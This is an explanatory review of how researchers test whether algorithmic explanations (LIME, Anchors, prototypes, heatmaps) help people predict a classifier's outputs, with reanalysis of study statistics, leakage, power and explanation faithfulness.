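# Why algorithmic explanations did little to help people predict what a classifier will do

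## What a simulation test measures and what the explanations look like

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Many accurate classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store the result as thousands or millions of numbers. A person cannot tell from reading those numbers why the classifier rated a particular applicant a bad risk. Explanation methods are algorithms that try to explain such decisions in a form people can read, such as a list of the words that counted most or a similar past case.

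People can like an explanation without learning anything from it, so researchers wanted a test that did not depend on opinion. They usually use prediction, because someone who understands a classifier should be able to say what it will output for an input they have not seen it classify. How well a person can do this is called simulatability. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, start from the linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs. People regard it as easy to understand because they can work out its output themselves. The paper calls a person who predicts a classifier's output a "meta-predictor". But prediction is only part of understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found that some participants accurately predicted a simulated AI's decisions yet described the wrong pattern when asked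 what it had used.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The two standard tests go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative and labels "This movie is not bad" positive.

In forward simulation, a user studies several reviews and then predicts how the classifier will label a new one, such as "Slow in places, but not bad". The prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even if the classifier is wrong, for example by labeling a glowing review negative.

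In counterfactual simulation, the user sees a review and the classifier's label for it, then predicts whether an edit will change the label. For example, the user learns that the classifier labelled "This movie is not bad" positive, then predicts the label for "This movie is not good". In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, the user has to say what must change for the classifier to give a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, switched to ready-made edits because that is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent their own. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, still used the original form. They had users change a single attribute of a wine or a mushroom, and counted the attempt as a success if the classifier's output flipped.

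A forward test requires users to apply what they learned from earlier examples to a new one, and Hase and Bansal did not let users look back at the earlier examples while they predicted. In their counterfactual test, by contrast, users could still see the explanation of the original review next to the edited review.

### Gain over a baseline

Simulation gain is accuracy at predicting the classifier with explanations minus accuracy without them, in percentage points:

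$$\text{gain} = 100 \times \left( \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[u_E(x_i) = f(x_i)] \; - \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[u_0(x_i) = f(x_i)] \right)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's output on test item $i$, $u_E(x_i)$ is the user's prediction with explanations, $u_0(x_i)$ is the prediction without them, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when a prediction matches the classifier's output and 0 when it does not. A user who gets 20 of 32 items right without explanations and 23 right with them has a gain of 9.4 percentage points. Colin and colleagues instead divide accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them, so their scores are not interchangeable with percentage-point gains. For example, a rise from 60% to 66% scores 1.10, while a rise from 80% to 86% scores 1.075.

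The subtracted term is the no-explanation baseline. People do fairly well without explanations because they know what a favourable review sounds like and can learn how the classifier tends to label reviews from the labels it gave to others. Hase and Bansal's users averaged about 63% on film reviews before seeing any explanations, where chance is 50%. Reporting only the later score would attribute this baseline accuracy to the explanations.

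Researchers disagree somewhat about how to measure the baseline. Hase and Bansal tested the same people on the same items before and after showing them explanations. Colin and colleagues object that people may improve through practice, so they assigned each condition to a separate group. To check that any benefit came from the explanation's content, they also added a control group that saw a map of the eye-catching parts of a picture, unrelated to the classifier. Using separate groups removes the practice effect but introduces differences between people, so it requires more participants, and Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150.

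For counterfactual tests, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the baseline prediction as $P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}})$ and the later one as $P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}})$, which adds only the explanation $e$. Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its known output and $x_{\text{cf}}$ the edited input.

### Leakage

An explanation can raise the score by giving away the answer, which is called leakage. LIME, a method that splits an output into weights for individual words, displays the classifier's predicted probability next to the weights. A user who sees that display for the review being tested can read off the label without looking at the words. Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward test showed the input and its explanation together, and Hase and Bansal point out that this makes the task trivial for many methods. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme case in which an explainer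 could print a full stop for every positive item and a comma for every negative one, and anyone who worked out the code would score perfectly.

The simplest remedy is to explain one set of items and test on another. Hase and Bansal did this in their forward test. In their counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation for the original input and predicted the output for an edited version. Baer and colleagues showed explanations on the test items but hid the output, so participants still had to know what the highlighted pattern meant.

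Explanations written in words are harder to protect. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They do not regard that as a fault in the explanation, and they correct for it afterwards. They sort the items by whether an observer can guess the output from the explanation alone, compute the gain within each group, and average the two:

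$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_{\text{not leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}}\right)$$

The averaging gives both groups equal weight, however few items one of them contains.

Leakage is still a problem when language models stand in for human users. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested a safeguard that replaces category names with labels such as "Class_0" so that the model cannot do the classification itself. A sham explanation they added, which only named the hidden category, scored higher than every real concept-based method in the comparison.

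### Balanced items and forced answers

A user can also score well by ignoring the classifier. Hase and Bansal's review classifier labelled about 81% of reviews correctly, so a good reader who judged each review on its merits would match its output about 81% of the time without knowing how it worked. They therefore balanced the items so that the classifier had got half right and half wrong, with positive and negative reviews equally common in each half. Always giving the true label then scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, each edit had an even chance of changing the classifier's output. Because the balanced test contains many more mistakes than users of a decent classifier would normally see, its scores don't show how accurately those users would predict the classifier in ordinary use.

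Balancing does not remove all shortcuts. Poché and colleagues gave language models a task description and the category names, without examples or explanations, and on several balanced datasets the models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time. Inputs that the classifier labeled correctly can account for at most 50 of those percentage points, so the models must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Presumably some inputs mislead a language model and a classifier in the same way. If those inputs also mislead people, that is another reason to subtract a baseline rather than compare scores with chance.

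Results also depend on whether users may skip items when unsure. In the *Anchors* study, 26 students could answer "I don't know", and Ribeiro and colleagues scored only the remaining answers. On a dataset about personal incomes, students who had seen one Anchors rule were right every time they answered, but they answered only 43% of the items. Students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% and were right on 68% of those. If both groups had guessed on the skipped items and got half of them right, the gap would have been much smaller, with about 72% correct for Anchors and 66% for LIME. Hase and Bansal required an answer to every item so that a method could not score well by covering very few cases.

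### What the user sees

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It deletes words at random from a review to make many variants, runs the classifier on each, and looks for word weights $w$ that reproduce the classifier's probabilities, with variants close to the original counting for more:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

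Here $z$ is a variant, $z'$ records which words remain in it, $D$ measures its distance from the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly distant variants lose influence. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short. For a review beginning "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", Hase and Bansal's users saw five words with their weights: "look" 0.15, "best" 0.10, "teenagers" −0.08, "they" −0.12 and "cynical" −0.18. These sum to −0.13. Added to a baseline of 0.54 they give 0.41, which is below one half, and the classifier had indeed labelled the review negative. (The reviewer liked the film.)

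An Anchors explanation is an if-then rule. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier will output positive. The algorithm builds a rule by adding conditions step by step. It tests each candidate on variants that keep the words in the rule and replace others with similar words, until the classifier gives the same output for at least 95% of the variants. Among rules that pass, it prefers the one that applies to the most cases. A rule can be as short as "if the credit score is 649 or below, predict a bad loan". Rules for borderline cases can be very long, and Ribeiro and colleagues show an income prediction whose rule needs nine conditions.

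A prototype model explains a prediction by showing a similar stored case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with stored typical parts, and Hase and Bansal adapted the idea to reviews and tables. Their version gives each input the category of the nearest stored case. The user sees that case, a score for the predicted category and up to six features that were important to the match. For the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", the stored case was a review of a film that "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and the display marked "but" and "funny" as important. Unlike LIME and Anchors, which can describe any existing classifier, a prototype model is itself the classifier.

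A decision-boundary path shows which edits to an input would flip the classifier's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives an everyday example, in which a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted one who earned £45,000. *xGEMs* (2018) searches for such a change by moving gradually through a generative model's internal representation of the data until the label switches. Hase and Bansal's method for text samples 10,000 variants of a review, picks the one that flips the output with the fewest changed words, and displays the changes one at a time with the classifier's score after each. One path turned a "bittersweet" film that was "rich with human events" into a "sappy" one that was "unique with human events". It also swapped "form" for "link", which made the sentence unnatural.

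Heatmaps colour the input itself. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), red regions of a photograph supported a label and blue regions counted against it. On one photograph that the network had correctly labelled "train", the red lay along the rails, which suggests that the network had learned to identify trains by the track. In text, heatmaps colour whole words, with stronger colours for more important words. People can misread the colours. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) found that people rated short words as less important, although the words had been coloured at random, regardless of length. Heatmaps and LIME's lists are both feature attributions, which score each part of the input for its contribution to the output.

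### Local and global explanations

All of these displays are local explanations. Each accounts for one output and holds for that input and its close variants. A global explanation describes general patterns instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the difference with a bank's reasons for rejecting one loan application and the general patterns a scientist studying galaxies would want. Bin Rawshan and colleagues give their users global explanations. They train a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and show either its weights for six attributes or its decision tree. The same weights or tree apply to every wine or mushroom.

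The difference matters a lot in a forward test because the user has to predict the output for a different input. LIME may correctly give "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", but it doesn't show where that weight stops applying, so a user who applies it to "This movie is not good" will go wrong. An Anchors rule does show where it applies, but it may apply to few cases. On data about released prisoners, each of Ribeiro and colleagues' rules covered an average of 4.8% of cases. Ten rules chosen to overlap as little as possible together covered about half, at least for a simulated user who remembered them perfectly.

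### What a gain requires

According to Baer and colleagues, an explanation has to reflect the classifier accurately, and that accurate information has to reach the user, for the user to understand the classifier better. In practice, the benefit can be lost at other steps too. Suppose a user has read the rule about "not" and "bad" and now has to predict the classifier's label for "Slow in places, but not bad".

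The rule has to be true of the classifier, a property researchers call faithfulness, correctness or fidelity. If the rule is that reviews containing "not" and "bad" are positive, but the classifier labels other such reviews negative, the user will answer wrongly and with confidence. The rule also has to apply to the question. A rule about "not bad" doesn't help with a review that lacks those words or with an edit that removes one of them. Finally, the user has to understand the features the rule uses, which is easy for words but harder for a patch of pixels or a similarity that exists only in a network's internal numbers. Colin and colleagues note that these requirements conflict, since a full list of a classifier's parameters is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader, while a readable simplification may mislead.

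Then the user has to remember the rule, perhaps after reading fifteen other explanations, and apply it, which with LIME means adding up weights. The rule also has to be new to the user. Someone who has already noticed from the labels that this classifier treats "not bad" as praise gains nothing by reading it in an explanation. Even a real gain has to be large enough for the experiment to detect. In a test of 32 items, a gain of 3 percentage points is about one extra right answer per person, and distinguishing that from luck takes many participants.

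## How large the measured gains were and how precisely they were known

Hase and Bansal, whose work later researchers have often borrowed from or disputed, compared five explanation methods under the same rules and found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. The experiment was too small to distinguish a useless explanation from a moderately useful one, so the other results do not prove that explanations don't help.

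### Who took the tests and what they did

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because several of the explanations involve probabilities. The students took the tests in person for $15 an hour. The researchers excluded two who failed a screening test of whether they understood the explanations and the procedure, and one who finished extremely fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with a different dataset and method, for a total of 39 user tests.

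The study tested five explanation methods on two datasets, making ten conditions. One dataset held 10,662 excerpts from film reviews. The other held records of 15,682 people, and the classifier had to decide whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Four of the methods were LIME, Anchors, prototypes and decision-boundary paths. The fifth, Composite, showed all four kinds of explanation together, in the hope that they would complement one another. The researchers assigned people to conditions at random until each condition had at least three complete tests, then assigned everyone else to Composite. Judging by the number of responses, most conditions had three or four people.

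The forward test had four phases. A user first studied 16 examples, each with its true label and the classifier's output, and then predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on the time available. The user then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the first phase of the counterfactual test, each user saw up to 32 inputs with their true labels and the classifier's outputs, plus an edited version of each input, and predicted the classifier's output for the edited version. In the second phase, the user repeated the task with an explanation of each original output. An algorithm made the edits by changing one to three entries in an income record at random, or by swapping a few words in a review for similar ones.

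Everyone who worked with a given dataset saw the same items, so no method could look better just because it was tested on easier ones. But this meant that each extra person added less information, and Hase and Bansal accepted the wider margins of error that resulted.

### The results

The tests yielded 2,166 responses, 1,103 forward and 1,063 counterfactual. Each response is one item that a user answered both before and after seeing explanations. The first table groups the responses by type of data.

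| Method | Reviews: gain | p | Responses | Incomes: gain | p | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | .834 | 190 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | .014 | 179 |
| Anchors | +1.71 ± 9.43 | .704 | 181 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | .234 | 215 |
| Prototypes | +3.68 ± 9.67 | .421 | 223 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | .711 | 192 |
| Boundary paths | −1.93 ± 13.25 | .756 | 230 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | .271 | 182 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | .486 | 320 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | .952 | 254 |

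The second table sorts the same responses by type of test.

| Method | Forward: gain | p | Responses | Counterfactual: gain | p | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | .197 | 190 | +5.25 ± 10.59 | .309 | 179 |
| Anchors | +0.86 ± 10.48 | .869 | 199 | +5.66 ± 7.91 | .140 | 197 |
| Prototypes | −2.64 ± 9.59 | .566 | 223 | +9.53 ± 8.55 | .032 | 192 |
| Boundary paths | −0.92 ± 11.87 | .876 | 205 | +2.48 ± 11.62 | .667 | 207 |
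| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | .618 | 286 | +7.36 ± 9.38 | .122 | 288 |

Gains are in percentage points. Before explanations, accuracy averaged 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on incomes. Grouped by test instead, it averaged 69.7% in the forward test and 63.1% in the counterfactual test. The ± figures are half-widths of 95% confidence intervals, which Hase and Bansal calculated by repeatedly drawing random samples from their own users and items and recomputing the gain each time. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least as far from zero as the one measured if the explanations had no effect.

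Only the gains from LIME on income records and from prototypes in the counterfactual test were statistically significant at the usual .05 level. On reviews, no method raised or lowered average accuracy by as much as 4 points. The Composite results provided no evidence that combining explanations helps.

The first table pools forward and counterfactual answers, so LIME's gain of 11.25 points on income records covers both tests. Neither table gives its gain on those records in the forward test alone. With both kinds of data combined, LIME's forward gain was 5.70 points (p = .197).

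*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports human accuracy in forward simulation as 81.9% with LIME and 70.7% without, but these are the pooled income figures. The error matters because the paper uses these numbers to validate SimEval, a test in which a machine-learning program stands in for the human participant. Correcting it changes the size of the human benefit used for comparison. The ranking of LIME above Anchors still holds, because LIME also did better in the forward-simulation figures.

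### What the intervals leave open

Hase and Bansal urged caution about the results because the intervals were wide. The calculations that follow are not in their paper but use only its published gains and margins.

LIME's interval on reviews runs from −8.6 to +10.6 points, so LIME may have hurt users noticeably, done nothing, or helped them about as much as it seemed to on incomes, where the interval runs from +2.4 to +20.1. The difference between LIME's gains on the two datasets is also uncertain, at 10.3 points with a margin of about 13 if the two groups are treated as independent.

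Of the 20 intervals, 18 include zero and 18 include a gain of 10 points, though not the same 18. All 20 include a gain of 5 points. Taken one at a time, the results are therefore compatible with every method adding 5 points on both kinds of data and in both tests.

An experiment that detects no gain shows that a method does not help only if its interval excludes any gain large enough to matter. None of the 20 intervals excludes a gain of 5 points. Two exclude a gain of 10 points, those for prototypes (upper limit 7.0 points) and Composite (6.4 points) in the forward test. Baer and colleagues allowed for this in their own analysis by adding a second test of whether the data rule out a drop in accuracy of 10 points or more.

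Averaged across methods, weighted by number of responses, the gain was −0.1 points in the forward test and +6.1 in the counterfactual test. Each average would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points if the five estimates were independent, but the real margins are wider because everyone saw the same items. Still, if explanations helped in this experiment, they more likely did so in the counterfactual test, where users could look at them while answering.

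### Two significant results among twenty

Running many comparisons makes it likely that some will look significant by luck. Hase and Bansal found two significant results. If the explanations did nothing, 20 comparisons at the .05 level would produce one false positive on average, and if the comparisons were independent, they would produce two or more about 26% of the time.

The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons the threshold becomes .0025, and both .014 and .032 are well above it. The correction is too strict here because the two tables reuse the same responses, so there are fewer than 20 separate pieces of evidence. But neither result would be significant even if we counted only the ten comparisons in a single table (a threshold of .005) or the five in a single column (.01).

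These data alone are weak grounds for saying that LIME works on tables and the other four methods do not. Both gains could still be real. LIME on income records is the best candidate for a real effect, and it has some independent support from other work on tables.

### How many answers it would take

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the .05 level, an experiment needs roughly the following number of independent answers with explanations, and as many again without:

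$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \bigl(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25\bigr)}{(0.75 - 0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

The 1.96 comes from the .05 threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. The second bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance. Most of Hase and Bansal's conditions had about 200 responses.

The comparison is rough because the participants' answers were not independent. Testing the same people twice removes some noise, so fewer answers are needed. But answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so 200 answers from four people carry less information than 200 from 200 people. The published margins of error already reflect both effects. Based on those margins, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain was at least 11 to 19 points, depending on the condition. For a true gain of 5 points, the chance in a typical condition was about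 17%.

Low power also inflates the estimates that reach statistical significance. When the margin of error is nearly 10 points, an estimated gain must be almost that large to be significant. If the true gain were 5 points, any significant estimate would be about double that or more. LIME's estimated gain of 11.25 points is therefore probably too high, even if LIME does help.

Hase and Bansal present an edited film review as a case where explanations worked. Three of six users correctly predicted the classifier's output for it before seeing LIME or prototype explanations, and five of six did afterwards, a gain of two correct answers.

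Larger experiments have the same difficulty. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per condition. They calculated that this would give 80% power to detect an 8.6-point difference in a one-sided test. Scores varied more than they had assumed, and a 6.6-point difference between their two best conditions was inconclusive.

### Practice, luck and the second look

Hase and Bansal's users always answered without explanations first, so practice could account for some of any improvement. Colin and colleagues object to this practice effect. They also argue that showing users the true labels during learning was unnecessary and a possible source of bias.

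Practice should raise scores in both tests. In the forward test the average gain was about zero, so practice cannot have added much there unless the explanations lowered scores. In the counterfactual test scores rose with all five methods, by 2.5 to 9.5 points. Helpful explanations would produce that pattern, but so would people doing better on a second look at the same edits. No group repeated the test without explanations, so we can't tell how much each contributed. This makes the prototype method's gain of 9.5 points harder to interpret, since it is only 3.4 points above the average for all five methods.

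Hase and Bansal checked for regression to the mean, in which a group that scores badly in the first round through bad luck tends to score better in the second. If this had produced their results, the groups with the lowest starting scores should have gained the most. Instead, the largest gain for each type of data and test came from a group that started above the overall average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it. They also estimated starting scores with a statistical model that pulls unusually low ones towards the average. These checks make luck in the first round an unlikely explanation for the main results, but they do not address the effect of practice.

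### Why the Anchors study reported larger benefits

Two years earlier, Ribeiro and colleagues had reported much better results for Anchors. Their 26 students looked at ten of a classifier's predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at two. After each step, they predicted what the classifier would do on ten new cases. Each student used one explanation method with income records and the other with records of released prisoners, where the classifier predicted whether a person would be re-arrested.

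The scores counted only the cases that students chose to answer, so the calculation that narrowed the gap between Anchors and LIME on incomes can be applied to the whole experiment. The columns headed "If guessing" assume that students would have got half of the skipped cases right. These figures are approximate and do not come from the paper.

| Explanations seen | Incomes: answered | Right when answering | If guessing | Re-arrest: answered | Right when answering | If guessing |
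|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 54% | 63.5% | 83.1% | 71% |
| One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 66% | 55.4% | 98.1% | 77% |
| One Anchors rule | 43.1% | 100.0% | 72% | 24.6% | 97.8% | 62% |
| Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 81% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 64% |
| Two Anchors rules | 62.3% | 87.4% | 73% | 45.4% | 95.8% | 71% |

For the classifier that predicted re-arrest, students who saw Anchors rules were right at least 95% of the time when they answered, against 83% without explanations. If the questions they skipped are counted as guesses, students did no better after seeing two rules than with no explanation, and did worse after seeing one. For the classifier that predicted income, Anchors still helped on the same count, but students who had seen two LIME explanations did even better.

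The coin-flip assumption is harsh, because students who had to answer would presumably do somewhat better than chance. Ribeiro and colleagues scored as they did because they wanted users to recognise when a rule does not apply, and someone who holds back in those cases is less likely to be confidently wrong. That is a useful quality in an explanation, but it is not the same as helping people predict the classifier across all its inputs.

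Other features of the design favoured a large effect. The round without explanations always came first, as it later did in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so practice could have raised later scores in both. Ribeiro and colleagues did not balance the cases by whether the classifier was right. Their students also had more room to improve on incomes, because before seeing explanations they correctly predicted only 54.8% of the cases they answered, while Hase and Bansal's users averaged 70.7% on income records.

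The samples were also small. All 26 students answered ten cases per dataset before seeing any explanation. If they split evenly between methods, each of the other rows in the table is based on 13 students. In that case, the perfect score on incomes comes from about 56 answers, and the 97.8% on re-arrest comes from about 32.

The students also predicted how a program would answer questions about two pictures. After they saw Anchors explanations, 93.0% and 98.9% of their predictions were right, up from 61.5% and 68.4%, but they made predictions for less than a third of the questions. With LIME, the share of their predictions that were right fell to 57.5% on the first picture.

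Hase and Bansal list three other early studies that tested people on the same items the explanations covered, so the explanations could give away the answers. They also found no earlier experiment that showed people the same examples without explanations as a comparison. Part of the drop from the early results to theirs therefore reflects stricter testing. The rest could be chance, given margins of error of about 10 points.

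### Ratings did not predict accuracy

Hase and Bansal also asked users to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME had the highest average rating for both kinds of data, 4.78 on reviews and 5.36 on incomes. Composite came second on both, although its measured gains there were small. Ratings were slightly higher when the classifier was right, but the difference was not significant.

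If people can tell which explanations help them, they should predict better after explanations they rate highly. The researchers checked this in the counterfactual test, where users rated an explanation and then predicted the output for the edited input. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points on reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points on incomes.

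These intervals have the same weakness as the main results. A rise of 5 points per step would add up to about 15 points between ratings of 3 and 6, which would make ratings quite informative. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out an association.

Later experiments had similar results, though. Baer and colleagues found that ratings correlated strongly with one another but only weakly with accuracy, with average correlations of 0.24 or less. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people predicted a language model's answers to yes/no questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

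### Later measurements

Experiments since 2020 have measured effects ranging from a loss to a gain of about 20 points. The largest gains come from settings where a heatmap or a weight indicates the answer fairly directly. Chen and colleagues, for example, asked people whether raising one feature of an input would raise the model's output, and LIME's weights bear closely on that question. SHAP, another method that scores each feature's contribution, did not help. LIME's gain there has a margin of error of about 14 points. Hong and Roth's gain has a margin of at least 5 points, so the true effect could be zero.

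The gains in the table are calculated from the accuracies each study published, and the figures for Colin and colleagues are averages over three test sessions. Baer and colleagues had no group without explanations, so no gain can be calculated for their study.

| Study | Participants | Data | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | 723, about 30 per condition | Photographs of huskies and wolves; leaves; foxes | +4 to +21; +4 to +10; −6 to 0 |
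| Chen and colleagues | 80, 20 per condition | Tables | LIME +20.8; SHAP −7.2 |
| Hong and Roth | 28 | Yes/no questions | +2.0 |
| Baer and colleagues | 200, about 50 per condition | Artificial time series | No baseline |

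## Explanations that misdescribe the model

LIME's explanations are usually somewhat inaccurate because they describe a surrogate model, not the classifier itself. This inaccuracy is an obvious possible cause of the small gains, and experiments show that it can seriously impair people's predictions. But many people in these experiments also predicted badly when the explanations were completely accurate.

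### How a surrogate goes wrong

LIME fits its surrogate model to variants of a single review, with one weight per word, so the surrogate can't represent how words change each other's meaning. The scores below are invented, and a score above 0.5 counts as positive.

| Variant | Classifier's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| This movie is not bad | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| This movie is bad | 0.10 | 0.375 |
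| This movie is not | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| This movie is | 0.60 | 0.325 |

If all four variants count equally, the best-fitting surrogate starts from 0.325 and adds 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". It labels the original review correctly but gets two of the four variants wrong. It also makes "bad" slightly favourable, which will mislead anyone who applies that weight to another review. Even the best fit is this poor because the classifier responds to the two words in combination, while the surrogate has to score them separately.

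LIME's variants of a review are another source of error, because LIME fits its weights to the classifier's scores for them and those scores may be unreliable. Reviewers rarely write fragments like "This movie is", so the classifier's training data contained few of them.

According to *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), a simpler surrogate imitates the classifier less accurately, but restricting it to a smaller region of similar inputs recovers some of that accuracy. This favours local explanations over global ones, although local explanations cover fewer inputs.

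Many heatmaps use no surrogate and instead estimate how much each pixel affects the output from the network's own internal calculations. These heatmaps can be wrong too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods produced maps that depended neither on the network nor on the data it had learned from. They compared these maps to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. Such a map can look convincing simply because it outlines the right object.

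The faithfulness of an explanation is hard to measure. One common test deletes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and checks how far the classifier's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that the result depends on how many pixels the tester removes at a time and what replaces them. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that outscored the best real methods on existing tests. For language models that explain themselves, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge faithfulness by how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model. That definition can't be used to test whether unfaithfulness causes the small gains in prediction, because any explanation that didn't help would automatically count as unfaithful.

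### What the errors cost

Some arithmetic gives an idea of the size of the problem. Take a classifier with two categories, and suppose the label that an explanation implies matches the classifier's output on a share $q$ of inputs. The user works out correctly what the explanation implies a share $r$ of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. The user's prediction is right when neither goes wrong. It is also right when both go wrong, because with only two categories the second mistake cancels the first:

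$$\text{accuracy} = qr + (1-q)(1-r) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(r-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, accuracy is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%. That is only 4 points above a baseline of 70%, which is about what Hase and Bansal's users scored on income records.

| Explanation matches classifier | User always applies it correctly | 90% of the time | 80% of the time | 70% of the time |
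|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of inputs | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| 70% | 70% | 66% | 62% | 58% |

In this example, the user's mistakes reduce accuracy more than the explanation's do. A perfect explanation would raise accuracy from 74% to 80%, while a user who made no mistakes would raise it to 90%. If users apply explanations correctly 80% of the time, an explanation has to match the classifier on more than 83% of inputs to beat the 70% baseline.

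The result depends on the assumption that the explanation's errors and the user's errors are independent. If both tend to occur on the same difficult inputs, more of them cancel, and accuracy in the example could be as high as 90%. If they never occur on the same input, accuracy falls to 70%. The formula also assumes that users rely on the explanation alone, but real users can combine it with what they already know and may ignore it when it looks wrong.

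### An experiment that controlled the errors

Baer and colleagues studied how people's predictions change as explanations get less accurate. They generated artificial curves so they would know exactly what a correct explanation should show. Each curve had 200 points and moved up and down at random. At a random place along it, they added a shape 30 points wide, either a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The random movement produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added shape was hard to spot. The "AI's decision" was the class of the added shape, not the output of a real classifier.

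A heatmap on each curve showed which part the AI had supposedly used. In the fully correct version, the highlighting was centred on the added shape. In the other versions, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the shape and the rest covered a neighbouring stretch of curve. All the versions had the same blur and a similar amount of noise. Even a correct heatmap didn't show whether a peak or a valley counted as Class A.

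The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each saw one version. They predicted the class of 20 practice curves and saw the AI's answer after each. They then did the same for 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would score 50% on average. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
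|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

The researchers had planned five comparisons before collecting data, each including their check for a fall of 10 points or more.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | Inconclusive |
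| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Lower |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Lower |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Lower |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | Fall of 10 points or more ruled out |

The three significant drops would remain significant after correcting for the five tests. Less accurate heatmaps clearly made people worse at predicting the AI. People did better than chance with correct heatmaps, and a 30% shift removed about three-quarters of that advantage.

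Baer and colleagues interpret the pattern as a threshold between 70% and 100% overlap, below which further errors make little difference. The evidence for a threshold is weaker than the evidence that errors reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% overlap (6.6 points) and from 85% to 70% (8.1 points), although only the second drop was significant. At 70% overlap, people were already only 4.4 points above chance, so accuracy had almost no room to fall further.

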